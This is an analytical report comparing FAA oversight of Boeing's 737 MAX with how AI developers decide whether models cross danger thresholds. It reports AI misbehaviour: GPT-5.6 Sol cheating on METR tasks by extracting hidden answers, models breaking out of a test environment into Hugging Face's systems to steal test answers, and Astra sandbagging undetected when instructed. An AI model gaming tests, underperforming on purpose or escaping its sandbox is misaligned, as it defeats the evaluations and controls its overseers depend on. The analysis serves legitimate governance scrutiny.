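FAA managers overruled their own specialists on the MAX too. The dispute was over the rudder cable, which is exposed to fragments if an engine breaks apart. In January 2017 a panel of FAA experts found that Boeing's way of showing compliance did not meet the minimum level of safety, and a review board agreed. The responsible manager closed the matter after deciding that the agency had followed all its rules. At least 18 FAA officials had recommended otherwise, according to the House committee.

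In February 2019 the FAA's Boeing office refused to let Boeing remove copper foil that protected the 787's fuel tanks from lightning. Boeing had already left the foil off about 40 sets of wings. The company appealed, and a week later FAA managers reversed the decision.

Managers may have had good technical reasons in these disputes, and an agency cannot let every objection stop an aircraft. But many FAA employees thought outside pressure affected such decisions. In a survey of its safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56 per cent of respondents in the certification service said outside pressure interfered with safety. Only a quarter of the 7,147 people surveyed replied, and unhappy employees may have been more likely to reply.

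Without delegation, the FAA would still have to trust Boeing, which would design the aircraft, run most of the tests and write the safety assessment. An FAA engineer reading the MCAS assessment would not have seen the assumptions it left out either. An FAA office of about 25 engineers could also hardly take over the work of some 1,500 representatives.

A manufacturer can reasonably certify familiar, low-risk parts, but on the MAX, Boeing's own assessment of the risk also largely determined how closely the FAA looked, which gave Boeing influence over what was delegated to it. AI developers have a similar influence when their own finding that a model is below a capability threshold determines how much further scrutiny the model gets.

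### Repairs to the aircraft and the rules

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, after 20 months on the ground. By then Boeing had added the sensor comparison and the limits on MCAS, and the FAA required pilots to train in a simulator.

The FAA also brought in a technical advisory board to review the redesign. A library guide from Union College says such boards conduct second reviews of a design and evaluate its procedures and training. The FAA has set up another for the Boeing 777X. These boards give the agency a second opinion on a manufacturer's reasoning from experts outside the certification team, which nobody provided for MCAS in 2016.

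Independent reviewers still need honest tests. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests during the 737 MAX's recertification. The tests measured how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, which Boeing had misjudged in the original certification. The new MCAS relies less on quick reactions, so an overly favorable result would do less harm than before. But the incident took place after two crashes and under intense public attention, when Boeing had strong reason to be careful.

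In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The law bars the FAA from delegating findings on a critical design feature until the agency has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including information about systems that can move the flight controls without a pilot's command. Either provision would have applied to MCAS if someone had recognised it as critical. The Act also lets the FAA impose larger penalties on companies that pressure their representatives.

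The FAA followed this in September 2022 with a policy on interference. Companies must now monitor for it, investigate every allegation and report the results to the agency, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. Representatives can speak freely with FAA certification officials at any time, which removes the barrier that Boeing's managers and advisers had created. This access helps less when a representative sees no reason to call because a worrying test result breaks no rule.

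A 2024 rule on system safety assessments brought American requirements closer to Europe's. It explicitly prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, whereas the earlier American rule required only that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable. A designer can therefore no longer defend a single sensor by arguing that it is reliable enough. But the ban covers only failures that the manufacturer has rated catastrophic. Boeing rated the MCAS failure major, so the rule would not stop a company from making the same mistake today unless someone first corrected the rating.

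Other changes have taken longer. The FAA accepted all 14 recommendations in the Department of Transportation OIG's 2021 report, but two were still open in June 2026. One is for the FAA to update its rule for derivative aircraft so that it deals properly with new technology in an old design. The other is to set firmer procedures for the group that evaluates pilot training, including formal records of what it approves. In 2016 an official in that group agreed by email to take MCAS out of the manual.

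People disagree about how much the rule for derivative aircraft contributed to the accidents. A special committee that the Secretary of Transportation set up after the crashes asked experts whether certifying the MAX as a new aircraft would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer design, and they consistently said no. A Boeing engineer who had worked on the MAX told the Senate that this was "utterly incorrect", because a new aircraft would have needed modern safety features such as a better system for alerting the crew. Better alerts might have helped the accident pilots work out what was wrong, but Boeing's representatives could still have checked MCAS with the same assumptions under a new certificate.

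### Have the reforms worked?

On 5 January 2024, a panel filling an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after it left Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier, according to the Department of Transportation OIG (2024). The NTSB found that four bolts meant to secure the panel were missing. The blowout resulted from an assembly mistake, so it does not show whether the FAA had become better at catching a wrong hazard rating.

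The Alaska aircraft shows the limits of final government approval. Every new aircraft needs an airworthiness certificate at the end of production, which confirms that it is safe to operate. The FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue these certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency must have issued the Alaska aircraft's certificate itself. But the defect came from an earlier step in the process, and a final inspection can fail to detect missing bolts once other parts cover the area.

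The following month, an expert panel that Congress had ordered in the 2020 Act published its review of Boeing's safety culture. It found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees. Boeing had reorganised its delegation unit to protect representatives from their managers, and the panel thought this had helped. But the company could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs, which weakened the representatives' right to speak to the FAA. Whistleblowers had raised similar concerns with the Senate Commerce Committee, which reported that the FAA was investigating continued pressure on representatives.

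The FAA nevertheless renewed Boeing's delegated authority for three years in May 2025. From 29 September that year, it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency issuing them in alternate weeks (FAA, 2025). On 20 July 2026, Boeing regained the authority to issue certificates for all aircraft of both models. The FAA (2026) explained that over eight months it had seen "comparable production quality findings" whether Boeing or the agency issued the certificates. It said its inspectors could now spend more time on earlier stages of manufacturing, where they had a better chance of catching problems.

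Alternating weeks between Boeing and the FAA was a sensible way to test the company. If Boeing had been passing poor work, inspections in its weeks should have produced different results from those in the FAA's. The FAA could compare Boeing's decisions with its own on similar aircraft instead of relying on the company's assurances. The agency's wish to move inspectors to earlier stages also fits the lesson of the Alaska accident.

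The comparison has limits. Boeing knew that the FAA was watching and which weeks were assigned to it. Similar findings could also mean that both sides missed the same faults, as can happen when a finished wall hides a defect. Eight months is a short time for judging rare failures, since the MAX carried passengers for 17 months before its first crash.

These certificates concern whether each finished aircraft matches the approved design, not whether the design is safe or whether Boeing rated its hazards correctly. Both aircraft that crashed could have matched the design in every respect that mattered to MCAS and still have had a system that one bad sensor could trigger.

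In a comparable test for design approval, FAA engineers would rate a sample of hazards without seeing the manufacturer's ratings, then compare the two sets. To rate MCAS, they would have needed to know about the full 2.5-degree movement, the false sensor reading and the alerts that came with it. The FAA could then have learned how often Boeing's ratings were too low and which assumptions caused the errors.

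## How does an AI developer decide that a model is below a danger threshold?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each write their own danger thresholds, test their own models and decide whether a model has reached one. To place a model below a threshold, a developer usually makes an inability argument, which uses low test scores to show that the model lacks the dangerous capability. This argument depends on how hard the developer assumes a malicious user would try. The developers can also change the thresholds, and all three have revised their safety frameworks since the start of 2025.

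### Who decides

The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. OpenAI was still applying its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in September 2026.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the thresholds | The chief executive and a safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them | The company | The company |
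| Who runs the tests | Company specialists, with outsiders "as appropriate" | Company staff, with expert assessments | Company staff, with outsiders "where required or appropriate" |
| Who signs off | The chief executive and the safety officer | Management, on the advice of an internal safety group | The company, on its internal judgment |
| Who may overrule | The board and a trust learn of the decision afterwards and must approve it only in one situation | Management may reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the process | The framework gives little detail |
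| What follows at a threshold | Safeguards that differ by threshold, and a delay only in some competitive situations | Safeguards before release, or during development at the higher level | A mitigation plan prepared in advance |

At Anthropic, specialists assess the company's models every three to six months and draft a risk report, which colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who administers the policy, then make the final decision. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to hold the company to its public mission. They need approval from both bodies only when the decision rests largely on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to a risk other companies already create, so they can find that a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous without the board's approval.

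Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer judges the work of their own employer, as Boeing's authorized representatives did, but the representatives acted for a public agency. Anthropic has some protections that the representatives lacked. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can anonymously report breaches of the policy to an executive outside the officer's control. Complaints about the officer can go to a board member. These arrangements help if someone at the company notices a mistake, but they help less if everyone there makes the same one.

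OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a required safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. The company's decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, under the oversight of a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The word "may" leaves unclear which decisions must be reviewed with the group.

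Less is public about who decides at Google DeepMind. The company added a governance section to its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026. A newsletter commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment with limited accountability to outsiders. On its web page *The Frontier Safety Framework*, the company commits to involving external parties only "where required or appropriate".

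### What happens when a model reaches a threshold

OpenAI has two capability levels, as The Decoder explains. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI paused much of the related research until the work could meet a tougher security standard. Its *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) concluded that the model had reached the Critical threshold and described the stronger safeguards it would need for release. OpenAI can therefore still release a model that reaches its highest threshold, provided the safeguards are in place.

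Anthropic's response depends on the threshold. If a model could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make biological or chemical weapons, the company applies filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, and security against model theft. It has a separate threshold for AI that automates AI research, which could make every other danger arrive sooner.

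Anthropic considers the automation threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It also considers the threshold met if AI progress doubles in speed, provided that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. At double speed, one year brings as much progress as two normal years. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of its use each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain, so a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

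A test score cannot settle whether AI has sped up progress enough to cross the threshold, because someone has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. METR, an outside evaluator, had already considered it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the threshold, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

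For this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It also plans security research, closer study of how its models behave, and risk reports with outside review. The finding does not by itself require the company to stop developing more capable models. Anthropic lists stricter measures that it thinks the whole industry should adopt, but says it cannot commit to following them alone.

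### The inability argument

Joshua Clymer and colleagues gave the inability argument its usual place among safety arguments in *Safety Cases* (2024). A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, a method that already existed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The paper sorts the arguments for an AI model's safety into four kinds:

- The model is unable to cause the harm.
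- Controls around the model would prevent the harm.
- The model would behave well even though it could cause the harm.
- AI advisers that have earned trust judge the model to be safe.

The simplest safety argument a developer can make is that the model is incapable of causing serious harm, because the developer then doesn't have to show that its controls work or predict how the model will behave.

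Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer wants to show that its model cannot help an unskilled person break into a hospital's computer network. The argument would run as follows:

1. The harm is an attack that shuts down the hospital's computers.
2. To make the attack possible, the model would have to find a weakness in a defended network and exploit it.
3. A set of simulated break-ins measures that ability, since nobody can try the model on a real hospital.
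4. The testers have drawn out as much of the model's ability as an attacker could.
5. The score is far enough below the threshold to allow for errors in the test and for later improvements to the model.
6. The model therefore cannot cause the harm.

The conclusion that a model is below the threshold depends on every earlier step being right. The developer might have overlooked another way into a hospital's network, since a model that is poor at finding software flaws could still write an email that persuades a nurse to give away a password. The simulated networks might also differ from real ones. If no security staff are watching them, they are easier to break into than a real hospital's network, so a low score is stronger evidence of safety. A low score is weaker evidence if the simulation leaves out something that helps attackers, such as old equipment nobody has updated. Boeing's simulator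 tests of MCAS had a similar fault, because they left out the alerts.

### How repeated attempts change the result

The assumption about elicitation can change the conclusion even if the model stays the same. Suppose a developer sets its threshold at success in 50 per cent of simulated break-ins. The testers give the model one attempt at each, and it succeeds in 20 per cent. The developer reports that the model is well below the threshold.

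An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again. If each attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, then each has an 80 per cent chance of failure. The chance that five attempts all fail is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 per cent

| Attempts at each task | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 20% |
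| 2 | 36% |
| 3 | 49% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 67% |
| 10 | 89% |

With four attempts, the same model is over the threshold, so its margin of 30 percentage points on a single attempt does not protect against an attacker who can keep trying. To stay below 50 per cent over five attempts, the model would have to score less than about 13 per cent on a single one, or less than about 7 per cent to stay below it over ten.

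Other kinds of elicitation add to this effect. If better tools or instructions raised the single-attempt score from 20 to 30 per cent, two attempts would be enough to pass the threshold, since 1 − 0.7² is 51 per cent.

The calculation holds only if the attacker can recognise success. Someone breaking into a network can tell whether they got in, but an amateur given five recipes for a biological weapon may be unable to tell the correct one from the four wrong ones. If they have to pick one at random, their chance of success is back to 20 per cent. Failed attempts can also make later ones harder, since a hospital that notices the first break-in may block the rest.

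The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, which is often not quite true. A model that scores 20 per cent with one attempt at each of 100 tasks might always succeed at 20 of them and always fail at the other 80, in which case more attempts would not help. Or it might have an even chance at 40 tasks and no chance at the other 60, in which case five attempts at each would raise its score to about 39 per cent. A single attempt at each task cannot distinguish these cases, so testers have to run the repeated attempts and count the tasks the model solves at least once.

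Whether the model is below the threshold therefore depends on who the developer expects to use it. The finding holds if users try once and give up, but probably not if they try five times and can see what works. A developer that tests a model only once is assuming that attackers will be incompetent. Boeing's "major" rating similarly depended on an assumption about users, in its case that pilots would be competent enough to respond within a few seconds.

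Anthropic's 2024 policy required its testers to match the elicitation effort it expected from potential adversaries. That standard was sensible, but someone still had to estimate the effort. The 2026 policy contains no figure for elicitation. In it, Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

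### When a developer can no longer argue inability

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely less on arguments about what a model cannot do as their models improved. Anthropic has since written a similar expectation into its policy for models that might sabotage the company's own work. When such sabotage is merely plausible, the case for safety can be fairly simple and rest mostly on the model's limited abilities. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer will probably also need to restrict and monitor the model's behaviour, and show that it does not tend to deceive people.

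Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the change. It makes eight claims to show that the risk from misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their developer did not intend, is acceptable. Only one, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, is an inability argument. Most of the others concern how likely a model is to misbehave and whether safeguards would limit the damage.

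A developer should also stop arguing that a model lacks a dangerous capability when it is no longer confident in a low score, even if it has no proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did this in August 2026, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical abilities in Astra and tightened its controls more than three weeks before it concluded that the model had them. This rule puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. If a model counted as safe until a test showed danger, weak testing would help the developer.

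The argument is harder to use if a model can recognise a test. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Unlike an aircraft's stabilizer, a model could perform badly on purpose. It would then get the same score as a model that lacks the ability, and extra attempts would not reveal the difference if it held back every time.

Once a developer stops arguing that its model lacks dangerous capabilities, it has to show that its safeguards work. OpenAI now describes several layers of protection, including isolated computing environments, monitoring, and training models to behave as intended. It introduced stricter requirements after its models attacked another company's systems during a test in July 2026, and concluded that isolation alone was not enough. The developer designs and tests these safeguards itself, so the conflict of interest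 remains.

### How the developers have changed their rules

An AI developer can avoid the consequences of a danger threshold by redefining it or by loosening what it promised to do when a model reaches it. The FAA defined the hazard categories for aircraft failures, so Boeing could put a failure in the wrong category but could not rewrite the categories.

Anthropic made the best-known change in February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) had described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic now commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, and this commitment ends if Anthropic believes it has lost its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model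 can make a strong case for safety, and this delay lasts until Anthropic matches them.

Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one careful company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument, though Anthropic admits that this situation had not yet arisen. But the change removes the commitment in a close race, when commercial pressure to continue is strongest. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

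Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants companies to slow down and proposes legislation to that end. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. These statements may well be sincere, but they leave the decision with Anthropic.

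OpenAI allowed for competition too when it revised its framework in April 2025. It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI explained the revision as a whole by saying that safety would increasingly depend on real-world safeguards as models improved, and that it wanted a sharper focus on the risks that matter most.

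In its revised framework, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous ability. Its first framework had included a critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interests. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its new definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi accepts that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but thinks OpenAI should still watch for it.

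Under the new definition, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is practical, since a threshold is of little use if nobody can tell when a model reaches it. But this requirement can also exclude a danger because nobody has found a good test for it.

In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI presented the rewrite as part of a general tightening of its standards. The new version could be stricter, but OpenAI will have to show that it is, because it is changing the rules as its models reach the old limits.

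Google DeepMind's recent changes appear mostly to make its framework stricter. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) described the third version as an effort to cover more kinds of risk and refine how the company assesses them. In April 2026 the company raised its security standard for models that people could misuse, adding protection against insiders and well-funded criminals. It also merged its rules on misaligned models with those on automated AI research.

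Anthropic has changed its testing rules as well as its commitments. Its original policy set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation and required a sixfold buffer between a tested model and the threshold. In October 2024 it replaced both with more general requirements, saying that specific methods can become outdated and that the science of testing was not yet mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. Both points are reasonable, but uncertainty about the right buffer is also a reason to keep a large one. In the invented example, a developer with a fixed buffer would have had to explain why 20 per cent was low enough, whereas a developer without one could decide what counts as low enough after seeing the score.

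Under a stricter rule in the same revision, Anthropic's staff had to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. The company had previously relied on tests chosen in advance. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly.

The threshold for automated AI research has changed most often, with revisions in April and July 2026 after the February rewrite. In July, Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were only keeping progress steady. Suppose progress would have slowed from a ninefold gain a year to a threefold one without AI, but AI tools kept it at ninefold. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, because two threefold years make a ninefold gain. This would not meet the threshold under the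 July wording, because progress must also be twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much.

Anthropic explained that the threshold should capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that steady progress gives no strong reason to expect that. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold as of 15 July, a week after the revision took effect. That timing looks convenient, but the company declared the revised threshold met four months later, so the change did not put off that finding for long. Anthropic also publishes a log of its revisions, so outsiders can see what changed. They could judge a change better if the company assessed the same models under both the old and new wording and published both results.

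## Have AI developers understated what their models can do?

No public evidence shows that an AI developer has knowingly rated a model below a threshold it had reached. OpenAI and Anthropic have both acknowledged that models reached thresholds, and OpenAI has done so before it had proof. The closest parallels to the MCAS rating are cases where tests could no longer determine whether a model had reached a threshold, and the developer decided by other means, such as a staff survey, a provisional cut-off score or a narrow reading of its own rules.

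### Thresholds the developers conceded

| Date | Model | What the developer conceded | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | High biological capability | Automated monitoring that can block answers |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | High hacking ability | Delayed automated access, vetting of some users |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 | Ability to help make known chemical or biological weapons | The filters and security that Anthropic attaches to this threshold |
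| September 2026 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Critical hacking ability | Paused training, a later release, restricted access |

The February 2026 rating is the best evidence of caution, because OpenAI was not sure that GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, had reached the High threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the testing and safety document that accompanied the release, describes three tests: puzzles from hacking competitions, flaws in web applications, and break-ins to simulated networks. The model did about as well as its predecessor on the first two, but it broke into 12 of 15 simulated networks, compared with eight. OpenAI regarded good results on all three tests as necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, so it could have argued that the model fell short, but it accepted the rating because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

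When OpenAI rated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High in November 2025, it also predicted that its models would cross that threshold in the near future.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex despite the High rating. Paying ChatGPT users could use it at once, but OpenAI held back full access through its programming interface, which would have let customers automate the model at scale, according to Fortune (2026). Security professionals had to pass vetting for the most sensitive uses. OpenAI also sent suspicious requests to an older model, though it expected this to affect very little traffic (OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*).

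OpenAI had much stronger evidence for GPT-6 Astra. In expert-led assessments, OpenAI found that the model could discover unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and run commands on the computer running it. The model could also gain full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. During a test on 20 recently disclosed browser flaws, Astra found and exploited two undisclosed ones.

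OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back a large training run until 28 August. It is unclear how much of this was due to the rating, because *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra came out on 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026)). OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers and warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, even work unrelated to security (Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026)).

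These burdens were real but modest. OpenAI gave Astra its highest danger rating and still put it on sale that month, whereas a catastrophic rating would very likely have forced Boeing to redesign MCAS. Admitting a danger is weaker evidence of honesty when the admission does the developer little harm. OpenAI would also have struggled, after the July attack, to defend a lower rating for a model that could do all this.

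### A survey of 16 employees

In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company, which was a threshold in its policy at the time. Anthropic had planned to rule this out with benchmarks, but Opus 4.6 roughly reached the scores at which they could no longer do so (Anthropic's *System Card* (2026)). The company still found that the model was below the threshold, relying mainly on staff impressions of how it handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of 16 employees.

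METR examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It found several weaknesses:

- The most reassuring answer to the key question was that the model was "unlikely" to replace a researcher within three months, defined as a chance below 50 per cent. An employee who put the chance at 1 per cent and one who put it at 45 per cent had to give the same answer.
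- The survey asked what a real junior researcher could do that "we don't expect to see" from the model, which may have nudged staff towards a low estimate.
- Five of the 16 employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic messaged these five to clarify what they had meant, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model.
- One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, which METR considered inaccurate.

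The follow-up could only lower the estimate of the model's ability, because an employee who had underestimated the model would not have received a message. METR saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard to change an answer, but it received only summaries of the conversations.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it probably would have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It was persuaded by its own measurements and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. That was good evidence by April, but the public use had not happened yet when Anthropic made its decision in February. Anthropic was probably right about the risk, but it had not shown this when it decided.

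Boeing too relied on expert judgment when it had no test that covered the new design. But Anthropic had partly protected itself against a mistake by promising to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5, to the standard that the higher threshold would require. It made this promise so that its compliance would not depend on such a subjective judgment. The blogger thezvi also thought the release was correct in *Claude Opus 4.6*, but warned that Anthropic's process was breaking down and might not give the right answer for Opus 5.

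Anthropic found that Opus 5 was not close to substituting for the company's research staff and had not caused a twofold speed-up in AI progress. In November, Anthropic declared the speed-up threshold met. METR's view in July was closer to that later conclusion, but this doesn't prove that the Opus 5 finding was wrong, since METR had claimed only that crossing the threshold was plausible.

### How a scoring rule moves a result

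A developer or an outside tester can also change a finding by changing how it counts results. In June 2026, METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon (METR, 2026). A time horizon is the length of software task a model can complete half the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. On one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

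METR calculated the result under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, for the same model and the same attempts. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that, under the usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February.

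An invented example shows why the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves two honestly, cheats on five and fails three. Its success rate is 20 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 40 per cent (two of five) if the cheating attempts are excluded, and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. Tasks of this length therefore fall within the model's time horizon only if cheating counts as success.

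METR's usual rule gives a model that steals test answers the same score as one that gives up. This makes sense for measuring useful work, because an employer who wants a working program gains nothing from stolen answers. It is less suitable for measuring danger, because the theft may take considerable skill. The following month, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to a hacking test.

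METR considered none of the three numbers a robust measurement. It instead relied on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI ability to conclude that the model was below OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. The July attack does not contradict this conclusion, since it demonstrated hacking, not AI research. But an independent evaluator still relied on judgment and the developer's figures, much as the FAA had relied on Boeing's.

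OpenAI scores biology tests in a way that makes its model look more capable, which a company trying to make its model look harmless would not do. Astra refuses many biology questions, and a refusal hides whether it knows the answer. On one set of 60 questions about laboratory work, it scored 63 per cent, below the 80 per cent that OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. OpenAI then counted every refusal as a correct answer, which added 16 questions and raised the score to 90 per cent (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)).

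### Provisional limits for biological weapons

OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology but not as Critical, the level at which a model could help an expert create a dangerous new threat. It based the lower rating on four tests of biological prediction, which it uses as stand-ins for the ability to design something harmful. For tests that Astra might have refused, OpenAI used a version that had not been trained to refuse.

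| What the model had to predict | Astra's best score | OpenAI's provisional threshold |
|---|---|---|
| How well altered virus shells assemble | 0.528 | 0.600 |
| How mutations change a human protein | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How well bat coronaviruses enter cells | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Which mutations appear as bacterial viruses evolve (lower is better) | 12.58 | 9.40 |

Astra missed all four thresholds, and on the virus-shell test it did no better than GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are reasonable grounds for a lower rating, but the thresholds are less firm than they look. OpenAI found them hard to set, and for three of the tests it drew on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. It expects to change the methods and the thresholds as it learns more.

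This survey was better than Anthropic's in one important way, because OpenAI asked outsiders where to set the threshold, while Anthropic asked its own employees whether its product had crossed one. But neither survey can show that the threshold is in the right place.

A low test score can be poor evidence of what a model can do. In one test, which OpenAI was retiring, the model had to pick out the proteins that would bind to a target from a set of five, without being told that only one would. Astra scored zero, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6 per cent. Picking one protein at random each time would presumably score about 20 per cent, so zero is hard to read as a measure of Astra's knowledge of biology. OpenAI also found that some earlier versions had worked out the number of correct answers from a label left in the test software.

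OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could also underperform in tests without being detected when instructed to. This evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it does not show that Astra held back on the biology tests, but it means OpenAI's monitors might not have noticed if Astra had.

### A narrow reading of the rules

The closest match to the MCAS rating is a dispute over whether OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex broke a California law. The law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks, and it forbids misleading statements about compliance. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports that the watchdog group the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law within weeks of its taking effect.

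OpenAI's framework called for extra safeguards on models with High hacking ability, in case a model deceived its developers or sabotaged their research. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. OpenAI replied that it needed the safeguards only if a model also had "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High hacking ability alone triggered the safeguards. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

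Even on OpenAI's reading, the case depended on the model lacking long-range autonomy, and OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust test for this. It used substitutes, such as a benchmark of computer tasks, and the judgment of its own experts. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already ranked first in the world on measures of autonomous work.

OpenAI's system card contains another reason for doubt. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model and saw it make progress on difficult hacking problems over tens of hours. A model that can pursue a long technical analysis may still be unable to plan and hide an act of sabotage, but what the center saw looks a lot like working independently for long periods.

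California's Attorney General declined to confirm or deny an investigation. A violation could bring fines running into millions of dollars.

As with MCAS, a costly requirement depended on a prediction that had not been properly tested, and OpenAI, like Boeing, resolved the uncertainty in its own favour. But OpenAI was much more open than Boeing. On the day of the release it disclosed its interpretation, the weakness of its tests and the government's observation, so its critics were able to object within a week.

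### Did the Hugging Face attack contradict a rating?

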